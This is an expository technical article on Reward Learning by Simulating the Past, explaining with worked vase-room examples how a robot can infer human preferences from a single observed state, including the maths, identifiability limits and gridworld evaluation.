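# Inferring what people want from a single observed state by simulating the past

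## The idea, and the tools it needs

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) is a method for inferring what people want from the state they have left their surroundings in. For example, a robot might get a single snapshot of a home when someone switches the robot on. RLSP treats the state of the home as the result of a person's earlier choices and searches for preferences that would have made that state likely. It belongs to reward learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system estimates people's goals from evidence because those goals are so hard to write down completely.

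The standard example is a room with a vase in it. Alice tells her household robot to go to the purple door but forgets to mention the vase, which is in the way of the shortest path. The robot can predict that taking this path will break the vase, but nothing in its instructions makes a broken vase worse than an intact one, so it takes the path.

Yet Alice has been living in this room, and the vase is still unbroken. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, reason from that fact by elimination. If Alice did not care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now. If she wanted it broken, she would certainly have broken it. The remaining possibility is that she wants the vase intact, which gives the robot a reason to walk around it.

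It is easy to rule out that Alice wants the vase broken, since she needed only one free moment to break it. Ruling out indifference depends on how often she had the chance to do damage. Suppose eleven equally short routes cross the room, one of them over the vase, and an indifferent Alice picks among them at random. The vase then survives a single trip with probability 10/11, about 91%, so finding it whole after one trip is almost no evidence against indifference. The chance that it survives twenty trips is about 15%, and for fifty trips it is below 1%. If no sensible route goes near the vase, finding it whole is very little evidence against indifference, however long Alice has lived there.

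The inference also has to separate what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain this in terms of effort. Keeping a vase intact takes care, and few sets of preferences would lead a person to take that care. But a vase gathers dust under nearly any preferences, so dust on it is not evidence that Alice likes dust. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the room changes when left alone. This kind of reasoning would also miss preferences for conditions that people did not bring about, such as oxygen in the atmosphere.

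Rohin Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Jordan Alexander, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan turned the argument into an algorithm at the University of California, Berkeley. Their 2019 paper, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, connects the forgotten vase to the frame problem, the old difficulty in artificial intelligence that a description of an action has to specify what stays the same as well as what changes. Designers of reward functions face the same difficulty, because they write down the task and overlook the many conditions that already hold and should continue to hold.

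A robot waiter that earns one point per dish served has a reason to hurry but none to keep oil off the furniture or avoid damaging the wine cabinet. Penalising the robot for changing anything would discourage such damage, but it would also discourage changes people want. Shah and Krasheninnikov imagine a robot that is sent to get coffee and buys a cup because making one would affect the water and the coffee maker. A robot could in principle use a snapshot to tell which changes Alice would mind. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, a dissertation on the same idea, Shah argues that the snapshot is particularly informative about what a robot should leave alone, which is what people tend to forget to specify.

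### A household as a decision process

We need a few standard definitions to turn the argument into a calculation. A *Markov decision process* is a mathematical description of someone acting step by step in an environment that responds to their actions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how states change, a reward function and a horizon $T$, the number of steps. In Alice's room, a state specifies where she is standing and whether the vase is whole, and at each step she can move in some direction or stay put.

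The *dynamics*, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability that state $s'$ comes next after action $a$ in state $s$. Stepping onto the vase's square leads to a broken vase with probability 1, or perhaps 0.9 if the vase is sturdy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes the "Markov" assumption that, given the present state and action, the future does not depend on anything earlier. For example, a broken vase has the same future whoever broke it. Reasoning backwards is harder because many different sequences of events can leave a room in the same state.

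A *policy* $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state at time $t$. "With the vase straight ahead, go left nine times in ten" is a fragment of one. The policy may vary with time because the horizon is finite: with one step remaining, Alice has no reason to set out for a distant door. A *trajectory* is the full record of what happened, states and actions in order:

$$\tau = (s_{-T}, a_{-T}, \dots, s_{-1}, a_{-1}, s_0).$$

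Alice begins in the start state $s_{-T}$ and acts for $T$ steps. The robot arrives at time 0, observes the resulting state $s_0$, and starts acting from there.

Shah and colleagues take the reward to be *linear in features*. A function $f$ lists measurable properties of a state, a vector of weights $\theta$ sets how much each is worth, and the reward is $r(s;\theta) = \theta^\top f(s)$. Suppose the features are the number of broken vases, whether Alice is on a carpet, and whether she is at the purple door, with weights −2, 0 and 1. Standing at the door with one vase broken then earns 1 − 2 = −1 per time step. This form is simple, but a person has to choose the features by hand, and the robot cannot learn a weight for a property that was left out. For example, if nobody included scratches on the floor, the robot cannot learn that Alice minds them.

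A planner ordinarily computes a policy from a given reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead infers a reward that explains observed behaviour. An observer who watches Alice detour around the vase on ten evenings might infer a negative weight on broken vases. That weight still applies after she rearranges the furniture, when copying her old path would no longer work. Gammelli and colleagues make the same point about driving. A robot that has memorised an expert's turns doesn't know what to do at an intersection the expert never visited, but one that has learned to prefer roads with higher speed limits can still choose a route.

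But behaviour rarely identifies a single reward. With all weights at zero, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with any demonstration by a perfect planner. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) distinguishes differences between rewards that never change the best policy, such as overall scale, from differences that do change it, though perhaps only in states the demonstrator never visited. The second kind is the concern for a robot that may go where Alice did not.

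### A person who usually chooses well

Perfect planning is a poor model of people in any case. Under it, one clumsy step can have probability zero for every reward worth considering, and the inference collapses. The usual repair is *Boltzmann rationality*: a person chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability, but does not always choose the best one. RLSP takes its version from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. In the notation of Shah and colleagues, three equations define it:

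$$Q_t(s,a;\theta) = \theta^\top f(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s';\theta)$$

$$V_t(s;\theta) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a;\theta)$$

$$\pi_t(a \mid s,\theta) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a;\theta) - V_t(s;\theta)\big)$$

$Q$ is the value of taking action $a$ now, which is the reward of the current state plus the expected value of the next state. $V$ is the value of being in a state before choosing an action. The computation starts after the last time step, where $V$ is zero, and works backwards one step at a time. Replacing the logarithm of the sum with a maximum over actions would turn this into value iteration, the textbook method for finding an optimal policy, so researchers call these versions of $Q$ and $V$ "soft".

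Suppose Alice can walk around the vase or through it, breaking it for good. Her weight on a broken vase is −1 per time step, two more states will follow this choice, and nothing else differs between the options. Going through is then worth 2 less than going around, say 1 instead of 3. The soft value is $V = \ln(e^3 + e^1) \approx 3.13$. Alice goes around with probability $\exp(3 - 3.13) \approx 0.88$ and through with probability 0.12.

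With two actions, the probability of choosing each depends only on the gap between their values. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73% for the better action, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. So the same dislike of breakage makes Alice much more careful when she expects to spend five steps with the broken pieces rather than one.

The soft value, 3.13, is slightly higher than the value of the best action. The average value of Alice's choice is about 2.76, and the remaining 0.37 is the entropy of her policy, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is. The Boltzmann policy maximises expected reward plus this entropy. Ziebart and colleagues derive the same policy from a statistical principle. Among all policies that reproduce certain averages in the data, they select the one with the highest entropy, which requires the fewest assumptions beyond those averages.

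The entropy is called *causal* because the uncertainty in each action is measured given only what the person could have known at the time. Gleave and Toyer show that the older maximum entropy method, which lacks this restriction, can model a person as taking risky shortcuts when outcomes depend on chance. It treats her as though she could choose a lucky outcome in exchange for a penalty.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and derives it from a short list of axioms. Pitis also notes that many versions of the model include a parameter β, which multiplies $Q$ and sets how reliably the person picks the better action, and that choices determine only the product of β and the scale of the reward, not each separately. The equations above fix β at 1, so the size of θ reflects both how reliably Alice chooses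 and how strongly she feels. A weight of −1 on broken vases might therefore belong to a careful Alice who mildly dislikes breakage or to a careless one who hates it.

Pitis also observes that the central axiom, which requires the relative odds of two actions to stay the same whatever else is available, fails when several options are really versions of the same one. In Pitis's example, a language model chooses among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other, and the paraphrases together get about 91% of the probability. The same happens with the eleven routes across Alice's room, ten of which are detours around the vase. When actions have certain outcomes, the model makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so equally rewarding routes are equally likely. If a modeller merged the ten detours into one option, the model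 would predict that an indifferent Alice hits the vase on half her trips instead of one in eleven. How strongly an intact vase counts as evidence about her preferences therefore depends partly on how the modeller drew the grid.

Another objection is that people's mistakes are not all random. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which studies people comparing the outputs of language models, proposes adjusting β so that observations distorted by bias count for less. This requires many observations to weigh against each other.

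### From full demonstrations to a single state

With complete demonstrations, fitting θ is a matter of maximum likelihood. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its start state times, for each step, the probability of the action and the probability of what the action led to:

$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t,\theta)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t).$$

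Only the policy terms contain θ, so after taking logarithms, the start state and the dynamics contribute only constants. Maximum causal entropy IRL therefore fits θ by maximising the sum of $\ln \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)$ over the actions Alice took. A reward of zero no longer trivially explains any behaviour, because with θ at zero the model predicts random actions, and purposeful behaviour is evidence against it.

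Ziebart and colleagues show that the gradient of this objective, the direction in which to adjust the weights, is the feature totals in the demonstrations minus the model's expected feature totals under the current θ. If Alice averages four time steps per trip on the carpet and the model predicts two and a half, the carpet's weight goes up. The adjustments stop when the two totals agree, so the fitted reward yields behaviour whose expected features match those of the demonstrations. Alice's true reward is assumed to be linear in the same features, so this behaviour earns the same expected reward as the demonstrations under her true weights, even if the fitted weights differ. Ziebart and colleagues also fitted a reward to five deliberately imperfect attempts at hovering a simulated helicopter. A controller optimised for that reward did at least as well as the demonstrations on the original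 objective.

If no demonstration contains a broken vase but the model still gives some chance of breaking one, only an infinitely negative weight on broken vases would match the demonstrated count of zero. Shah and colleagues keep the weight finite with a Gaussian prior, which favours small weights. Gleave and Toyer note that the simple gradient also assumes that chance events occur in the data as often as the dynamics imply. This is reasonable for a large set of demonstrations but unsafe for a small one, so Shah and colleagues derive an exact gradient for a single trajectory.

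The robot in Alice's room doesn't have even a single trajectory. It sees only the final state $s_0$, not the actions or earlier states that led to it. It therefore can't add up the probabilities of actions or match feature totals over a trajectory, and has only the features of that one state. The dynamics, which dropped out of the fit as constants, now affect it directly, because they determine which pasts could have ended in this room and how easily. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the robot knows the dynamics and has a hand-written list of features, assumptions they call unrealistic. Instead of the probability of a trajectory, they maximise $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$, the probability that a person with weights θ would have left the room as the robot finds it, summed over every past that leads there.

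## The probability of a snapshot, and how to maximise it

To get the probability of the snapshot, Shah and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the trajectories τ that end in it:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

A trajectory that can't happen, such as one in which a broken vase becomes whole, contributes zero to the sum. Every term includes the probability of the start state, so either the robot must know where Alice began, or someone must give it a distribution over the possible start states.

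### Three chances to break a vase

The sum fits on one line if we simplify Alice's room. Suppose the room contains only a vase, and at each of $T$ steps Alice is either careful or careless. One careless step breaks the vase permanently. She still chooses between the two after that, but her choices have no effect. The only feature is 1 when the vase is broken and 0 when it is intact, so θ is the reward for each time step with a broken vase. The vase is intact at the start and when the robot observes it.

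With $T=3$ there are eight possible sequences of choices. Outcomes here are certain, so the Boltzmann model makes each sequence's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Being careful three times gives no broken steps and a weight of $e^0 = 1$. If Alice is careless only at the last step, the vase is broken in one state, $s_0$ itself, and the weight is $e^\theta$. If she is first careless at the second step, the vase is broken in two states. Two sequences fit that description, because her last choice is free, and together they weigh $2e^{2\theta}$. The four sequences that begin with a careless step weigh $4e^{3\theta}$. For any horizon, the same count gives

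$$p(\text{intact} \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{T} 2^{\,j-1} e^{j\theta}}.$$

An indifferent Alice (θ = 0) leaves the vase intact with probability 0.125 at $T=3$. The probability rises to 0.544 at θ = −1 and 0.846 at θ = −2. If she likes broken vases (θ = +1), it is 0.010.

Multiplying the probabilities of Alice's choices at each step gives the same numbers. At θ = −1 she is 89% likely to be careful at the first step, 83% at the second and 73% at the third, and the product is 0.544. Her care declines because the model stops counting reward at time 0, so a vase broken at the last step lowers her reward for one step instead of three. A real Alice would still be living in the room after the robot arrived, so she would not have this reason to become less careful.

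A longer horizon strengthens the evidence against indifference. At $T=3$, the intact vase is 4.4 times as probable under θ = −1 as under θ = 0. At $T=10$ it is about 440 times as probable, because an indifferent Alice has only one chance in 1,024 of never being careless. But the longer history adds little evidence about how strongly she minds, since the ratio of the vase's probability under θ = −2 to its probability under θ = −1 rises only from 1.6 to 2.0. When Shah and colleagues varied the assumed horizon in their small simulated worlds, the robot performed worse if the horizon was too short, since one or two actions could have served many goals. A horizon that was too long still led to correct inferences about what the robot should not do, though it could spoil inferences about tasks Alice wanted done.

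The figure of 440 also depends on the model counting "careful" and "careless" as two actions even after the vase is broken, when they have the same effect. If a broken vase left Alice with only one action, there would be 11 possible sequences over ten steps instead of 1,024. An indifferent Alice would then leave the vase intact one time in eleven, and the ratio would fall from 440 to about 7. Pitis described this sensitivity to duplicate actions, which compounds at every step over a long horizon.

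RLSP's sum over pasts is a special case of an earlier likelihood from Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2018), *Inverse reinforcement learning from summary data*. In their setting, an observer sees only a summary of each trajectory. For example, the observer knows how long Alice's commute took and wants to infer what scenery she likes. To compute the likelihood, they multiply the probability of each plausible path by the probability that it would produce the observed summary, then add up the results. If the summary is the last state and there is only one observation, this is RLSP's likelihood.

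Kangasrääsiö and Kaski identify finding and summing all those paths as the main difficulty and offer two approximations. The first simulates many paths forwards under a candidate reward and averages the probability that each would produce the observed summary. If none of the paths could produce it, the estimated likelihood is exactly zero. With an indifferent Alice and ten steps, a thousand simulated runs would have about a 38% chance of containing no intact vase. They suggest adding a small constant to avoid an estimate of zero. The second approximation accepts simulated summaries that are close to the real one. Both methods work with rewards that aren't linear in features, and neither needs a formula for the dynamics as long as the observer can simulate them. RLSP is less general in these respects, but it computes an exact gradient.

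### The gradient averages over simulated pasts

RLSP finds the best θ by gradient ascent: start somewhere, compute which small change in θ would raise $\ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ fastest, make that change and repeat. The derivation needs one identity, that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Applying it first to the snapshot and then to each trajectory τ that ends in $s_0$ gives

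$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{p(s_0 \mid \theta)} \sum_{\tau} \nabla_\theta\, p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} \frac{p(\tau \mid \theta)}{p(s_0 \mid \theta)}\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

The fraction on the right is $p(\text{past} \mid s_0, \theta)$, the probability that this particular past happened, given the snapshot and the current guess about Alice. The factor after it is the gradient that ordinary IRL would use if someone had recorded that whole trajectory as a demonstration. So RLSP averages the IRL gradients for every past that could have led to the snapshot, weighting each by the probability of that past.

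The IRL gradient for a recorded sequence is the number of broken steps in it minus the expected number. At θ = 0 and $T=3$, all eight sequences are equally likely, so the expected number is (1 + 2·2 + 4·3)/8 = 17/8. Only one past leads to an intact vase, so the average over pasts has a single term, 0 − 17/8, or about −2.1. Seven pasts lead to a broken vase, and they average 17/7 broken steps, which gives a gradient of 17/7 − 17/8, or about +0.3. Finding the vase intact therefore pushes θ down seven times as hard as finding it broken pushes θ up. An indifferent Alice would break the vase in seven cases out of eight, so a broken vase is poor evidence that she wanted it broken.

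The weights on the pasts change as θ changes. If Alice is indifferent to breakage, each of the seven pasts that end in a broken vase has a weight of 14%. If the current guess is θ = −1, the past in which she slips only at the last step gets 44%, because someone who dislikes breakage is more likely to have had a recent accident than to have lived with the pieces for three steps. RLSP therefore has to simulate the past again after every adjustment to θ.

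Uncertainty about the start state can matter here too. If the vase was equally likely to be broken or intact when Alice arrived, the gradient from observing a broken vase falls from 0.30 to 0.14, because it may have been broken already. The gradient from observing an intact vase doesn't change, because no one can repair a vase in this world.

Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, had already used weights of this kind. They studied an intruder who wants to learn a patrolling robot's habits while staying out of its sight, and who relies mostly on the sound of its movement. Their method alternates between weighting every possible trajectory by its probability given the sounds and the current reward, and refitting the reward to the weighted average of the trajectories' features. But the intruder hears something at every step, whereas Alice's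 robot gets one observation at the end.

Shahryari and Doshi describe their problem as non-convex, and hidden steps cause the same difficulty for RLSP. When outcomes are certain and the start is known, $\ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ is the logarithm of a sum over pasts that end in $s_0$, minus the logarithm of a sum over all pasts. If only one past ends in $s_0$, as for the intact vase, the curve has no false peaks. If many quite different pasts do, the curve can have several peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at one that isn't the highest.

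### One trajectory, and a correction for luck

What remains is the gradient for a single trajectory. Only Alice's policy depends on θ, and the logarithm of her policy is $Q_t - V_t$, so the task is to differentiate the soft values. Differentiating $V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a)$ gives the average of the gradients of $Q_t$ over Alice's possible actions, weighted by how likely she is to take them. Each of those equals the features of the current state plus the expected gradient of $V$ at the next state. Unrolling this to the end of the horizon shows that the gradient of $V_t(s)$ is

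$$F_t(s) = \text{the expected total of } f \text{ from time } t \text{ to time } 0, \text{ starting in } s.$$

The gradient for one trajectory is then a sum with one term for each of Alice's choices:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{t=-T}^{-1} g_t(s_t,a_t), \qquad g_t(s,a) = f(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, F_{t+1}(s') - F_t(s).$$

Each $g_t$ is the expected feature total just after Alice chooses an action, minus the expected total just before. In the vase example at θ = 0, the expected number of broken steps is 2.125 at the start. It falls to 1.25 after one careful step, so that choice contributes −0.875. The second and third careful steps contribute −0.75 and −0.5, and the three contributions again add up to −17/8.

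Shah and colleagues also rearrange this sum in a way that is easier to compare with the gradient of Ziebart and colleagues:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s_t) \;-\; F_{-T}(s_{-T}) \;+\; \sum_{t=-T}^{-1} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[F_{t+1}(s'_{t+1})\big] - F_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \Big).$$

The first two terms are the familiar ones, the features in the demonstration minus the features expected under the model. The last sum corrects for luck by comparing, at each step, what Alice could expect from her action with what she could expect once the outcome was known. The correction is zero if every action has one certain outcome.

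Suppose instead that a careless step breaks the vase with probability 0.9, and that Alice takes just one step. At θ = 0 she is careless half the time, so the expected number of steps with the vase broken is 0.45. If she was careless but the vase survived, the uncorrected gradient is 0 − 0.45 = −0.45, as if she had protected it. The correction adds the 0.9 expected from her careless step, which makes the gradient +0.45, and the positive sign is right because she chose to risk breaking the vase.

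The robot sees only that the vase is intact, so it can't tell whether Alice was careful or lucky. Given the snapshot, the probability that she was careful is 10/11. The weighted average of the two gradients is −0.37. The uncorrected formula gives −0.45 for both pasts, which overstates the evidence.

*Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, by Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), samples pasts backwards with learned models and omits this correction on the grounds that it takes a lot of computation and is zero in expectation. The correction does average to zero over everything that might follow from Alice's choices, but not necessarily over only the pasts that end in a given snapshot. Here, its average over those pasts is 0.08.

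In a more random environment, RLSP needs the correction to distinguish the effects of Alice's actions from changes that happened by chance. Without it, RLSP can infer preferences she doesn't have. Suppose each day is sunny with probability one half, whatever Alice does, and the robot arrives on a sunny day. The simulated pasts then contain half a sunny day more than the expected number under the model, so the uncorrected gradient puts a positive weight on sunshine. With the correction, the gradient is zero because Alice's choices don't affect the expected amount of sunshine.

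Ordinary IRL provides some evidence that exact gradients are worth computing. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) showed that the published algorithms for the older maximum entropy method, which lacks the causal restriction, computed only approximate gradients when outcomes depend on chance. Their exact version recovered rewards better in experiments.

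### Computing the gradient without listing the pasts

RLSP uses dynamic programming to avoid listing every possible past. Even if Alice's room had only 100 states and five actions, ten steps would allow almost ten million sequences of actions from a single start. Dynamic programming can handle pasts together when they pass through the same state at the same time, because they then have the same possible futures.

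The computation first works backwards from time 0. It finds the soft values and the policy, and along with them the expected feature totals:

$$F_0(s) = f(s), \qquad F_t(s) = f(s) + \sum_{a,s'} \pi_t(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a)\, F_{t+1}(s').$$

It then works forwards from the start state with two more quantities. One is $p_t(s)$, the probability that the world is in state $s$ at time $t$. The other is $G_t(s)$, the gradient of that probability with respect to θ:

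$$p_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} p_t(s)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a),$$

$$G_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \big( p_t(s)\, g_t(s,a) + G_t(s) \big).$$

The base cases are the given distribution $p_{-T}$ and $G_{-T}(s) = 0$, since Alice's preferences had no influence on where she started. The rule for $G$ follows from the product rule. Changing θ changes the probability of reaching $s'$ partly by changing Alice's latest choice (the term with $g_t$) and partly by changing how likely she was to be in $s$ before it. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then $G_0(s_0)/p_0(s_0)$.

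For the vase with $T=3$ and θ = 0, the whole computation fits in a small table.

| Time | $F_t$, intact | $F_t$, broken | $g_t$ for being careful | $p_t$, intact | $G_t$, intact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 2.125 | 4 | −0.875 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | 1.25 | 3 | −0.75 | 0.5 | −0.4375 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.4063 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | | 0.125 | −0.2656 |

Dividing −0.2656 by 0.125 gives −2.125, or −17/8, as before.

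At each step the recursions visit every combination of state, action and next state, so the time to compute one gradient is proportional to $T \times |S|^2 \times |A|$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. $F$ and $G$ also need one number per feature. If every action has only one possible outcome, one factor of $|S|$ disappears. In the room with 100 states, the recursions visit at most 500,000 transitions, instead of the ten million sequences. Doubling the horizon doubles the computation but squares the number of sequences.

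The number of states makes this computation hard. A room with twenty objects, each in one of two conditions, has over a million states, even without counting Alice's position. RLSP also has to repeat the whole computation for every adjustment to θ. Lindner and colleagues therefore call the average over pasts intractable in general and use sampling instead.

### What the prior has to supply

In the vase example, the gradient at any θ is minus the expected number of broken steps under the model. That number shrinks as θ falls but never reaches zero, so lowering θ always makes an intact vase more probable. The probability is already 0.993 at θ = −5, and it is higher still at θ = −6. Maximum likelihood alone therefore has no finite solution when the only data is a single snapshot of an intact vase. With many recorded trips, an occasional breakage would make the solution finite.

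The Gaussian prior that Shah and colleagues use adds a term to the gradient that pulls θ towards zero. With a standard normal prior, the best θ at $T=3$ is the point where −θ equals the expected number of broken steps, about −0.92. An Alice with this weight would have left the vase intact only about half the time. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 3 moves the estimate to −1.95. Lengthening the horizon to ten steps, with the original prior, moves it only to −1.16, even though the evidence against indifference is a hundred times stronger. The intact vase therefore determines the weight's sign, but its size depends largely on the choice of prior. The size matters when a robot has to trade the vase against something else, such as a faster route.

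A point estimate also doesn't show how uncertain the robot should be. Shah and colleagues describe a variant that samples many rewards from the posterior, but found it slower and noisier.

For other features, the likelihood is the same at every weight. Suppose dust builds up by one unit per step whatever Alice does, and the designer adds dust as a second feature. Every three-step trajectory then collects the same total, 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 units. The factor $e^{6\theta_{\text{dust}}}$ multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator of the example's formula, so it cancels. The gradient for dust is zero at any weight, and the prior leaves the weight at zero. This formalises the remark that the presence of dust is not evidence that Alice likes it.

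However, RLSP gives dust a weight of zero both when Alice doesn't care about it and when she hates it but could do nothing about it, so a robot that plans with the fitted weights treats these cases alike.

### Why the reward needs a short list of features

Lindner and colleagues argue that the method would fail if the hand-written feature list were dropped and the reward could be any function of the state, such as a neural network trained on the same gradient. Their reason is that a single state doesn't contain enough information to work out which properties matter. The learned reward would likely be 1 for the observed state and 0 for everything else.

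Suppose Alice also leaves a newspaper in one of ten places at each step, and the robot finds an intact vase and a newspaper on the armchair. If Alice has θ = −1 for broken vases and no preference about newspapers, the probability of this exact snapshot is 0.544 × 0.1, or about 0.054. A large enough reward for exactly this arrangement, with none for any other, pushes the probability close to 1. Maximising the probability would therefore favour this degenerate reward, which fits about eighteen times better. But it is useless as a description of Alice, because it makes moving the newspaper to the table as bad as smashing the vase.

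If the number of broken vases is the only feature, the reward can't refer to the newspaper. Every arrangement with an intact vase gets the same reward, including arrangements the robot has never seen. Making the reward linear in the features thus lets the robot infer something about other states from a single snapshot. But a reward with one feature for every possible state would also be linear, and the collapse would return. A *short* list of properties that people might plausibly care about prevents this, but the likelihood doesn't provide that list.

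Adding "newspaper on the armchair" as a second feature is enough to cause problems. Under the standard normal prior, its weight is about 0.80, nearly as large as the vase's 0.92, although the newspaper had to be somewhere. A longer horizon helps a little because it strengthens the evidence about the vase and leaves the newspaper's weight unchanged. But the model doesn't distinguish accidental details from intended ones. If Alice controlled a feature, and random behaviour would rarely produce its value in the snapshot, the model treats that value as evidence of what she wants.

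A milder form of the problem remains even with a sensible list. Shah and colleagues expect the inferred reward to rate the observed state as highly as any other, because RLSP assumes that Alice ended up there while pursuing that reward. In the vase example, this is true for every negative θ. A robot with no other goal would then tend to do nothing, which Shah calls a "status quo bias".

### What complete behaviour would reveal

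How much of this ambiguity comes from seeing only a snapshot? Rewards are ambiguous even to an observer who knows exactly how likely Alice is to take each action in every state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study people who maximise reward plus entropy, as in the Boltzmann model, over an unlimited horizon in which later rewards count for less. They prove that one can pick *any* values $v(s)$ for the states and find a reward that produces both the observed policy and those values. When entropy has a weight of 1, that reward is

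$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where γ is the factor by which each further step of delay discounts a reward. A count of unknowns shows why. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy provides only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves $n$ numbers free. Behaviour reveals how good an action is overall, without revealing how much of that is immediate reward and how much is the value of where the action leads.

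RLSP avoids much of this by assuming that reward depends only on the state. For such rewards, Cao and colleagues give conditions under which the policy determines the reward up to an added constant. When outcomes are certain, the states must form a single linked group, where two states are linked if different actions can lead to them from a common state. Intact and broken are linked because Alice can reach either one from an intact vase. Under RLSP's finite horizon, her behaviour determines θ even more directly. If an observer knew that she was careful with probability 73% at the last step, they could solve $1/(1+e^{\theta}) = 0.73$ to get θ ≈ −1.

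Many snapshots would also work in this tiny world. If many Alices with the same preferences each lived in an identical room for three steps, and the vase was intact in 54% of the rooms, then θ would again have to be about −1, because the formula gives a different percentage for every θ. The vase example therefore needs a prior because we have only one draw from the distribution of final states. In larger worlds, the theoretical limits also apply. For instance, Cao and colleagues point out that behaviour gives no information about the reward of states a person could never reach.

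*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) covers rewards that may also depend on the action and its outcome. Two such rewards are indistinguishable, meaning they lead to the same maximum causal entropy policy, exactly when two kinds of change can turn one into the other. *Potential shaping* adds reward when a person enters a state and subtracts it, adjusted for discounting, when they leave. *S′-redistribution* moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward.

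Neither change matters while the surroundings stay the same, because the rewards still rank all policies identically. Skalse and Abate stress that this assumes the person follows the model. It also doesn't carry over when the dynamics change after learning. In their framework, Alice could lose 1 whenever a careless step breaks the sturdy vase, or 0.9 for every careless step, whether or not the vase breaks. She would behave the same way in both cases, since a careless step breaks the vase nine times in ten.

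The two rewards give different results when a gentler robot takes over, whose careless steps break the vase only one time in ten. Under the first, a careless step now reduces the robot's reward by 0.1 on average, while under the second it still reduces it by 0.9. Watching Alice in her own room, however long, could not show which reward is right. RLSP's rewards depend only on the state, so it rules out the second by assumption.

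## The room with a vase, near and far

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, simulated worlds in which Alice and the robot move from square to square. These worlds have few enough states for RLSP to compute the gradient exactly. Two are versions of the room with a vase, one where Alice could easily have walked into the vase and one where she had no reason to go near it.

### How the tests work

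Each gridworld has two reward functions. The *true reward* contains everything Alice wants. The *specified reward* is what she tells the robot, and by design it leaves out something she cares about. Lindner and colleagues, who reused the gridworlds in 2021, give the weights for the vase rooms. The true reward is 1 for each time step at the purple door, minus 1 for each time step with a broken vase. The specified reward includes only the door term.

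RLSP gets the observed state $s_0$ and, in the main experiments, the start state $s_{-T}$ as well. It infers weights $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$ and adds them to the specified ones:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}.$$

The number λ sets how much Alice's instruction counts relative to the inferred preferences. Adding the two rewards is a simple heuristic, and Shah and colleagues also tried another.

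The inferred reward alone would be a poor test. It is biased toward the status quo, so the robot would probably do nothing, and the vase would survive no matter what RLSP had learned about vases. The instruction to go to the purple door gives the robot a reason to move.

The score is the robot's expected true reward as a share of the most that any policy could earn. Suppose the robot has 20 time steps. The short route breaks the vase at step 3 and reaches the purple door at step 6, while a detour around the vase reaches the door at step 8. The detour earns 13, the best possible total. The short route earns 15 for the door and loses 18 for the broken vase, for a total of −3, or −23% of the best. A robot that never moves scores zero.

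Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to measuring performance against the optimum because this can't distinguish a robot that helps too little from one that does harm. Suppose we moved the zero point of the true reward by adding 1 for each step with an intact vase, instead of subtracting 1 for each step with a broken one. Alice's preferences would be the same, but every total would rise by 20. The robot that breaks the vase would now score 17/33, or 52%, which looks like a partial success. The robot that never moves would score 61%.

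Marklund and colleagues propose comparing a robot's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed it, and count anything worse as detrimental. By that standard, the short route is harmful no matter where the zero point is set. Their example of harm that is "hardly catastrophic" is also a robot that knocks over a vase.

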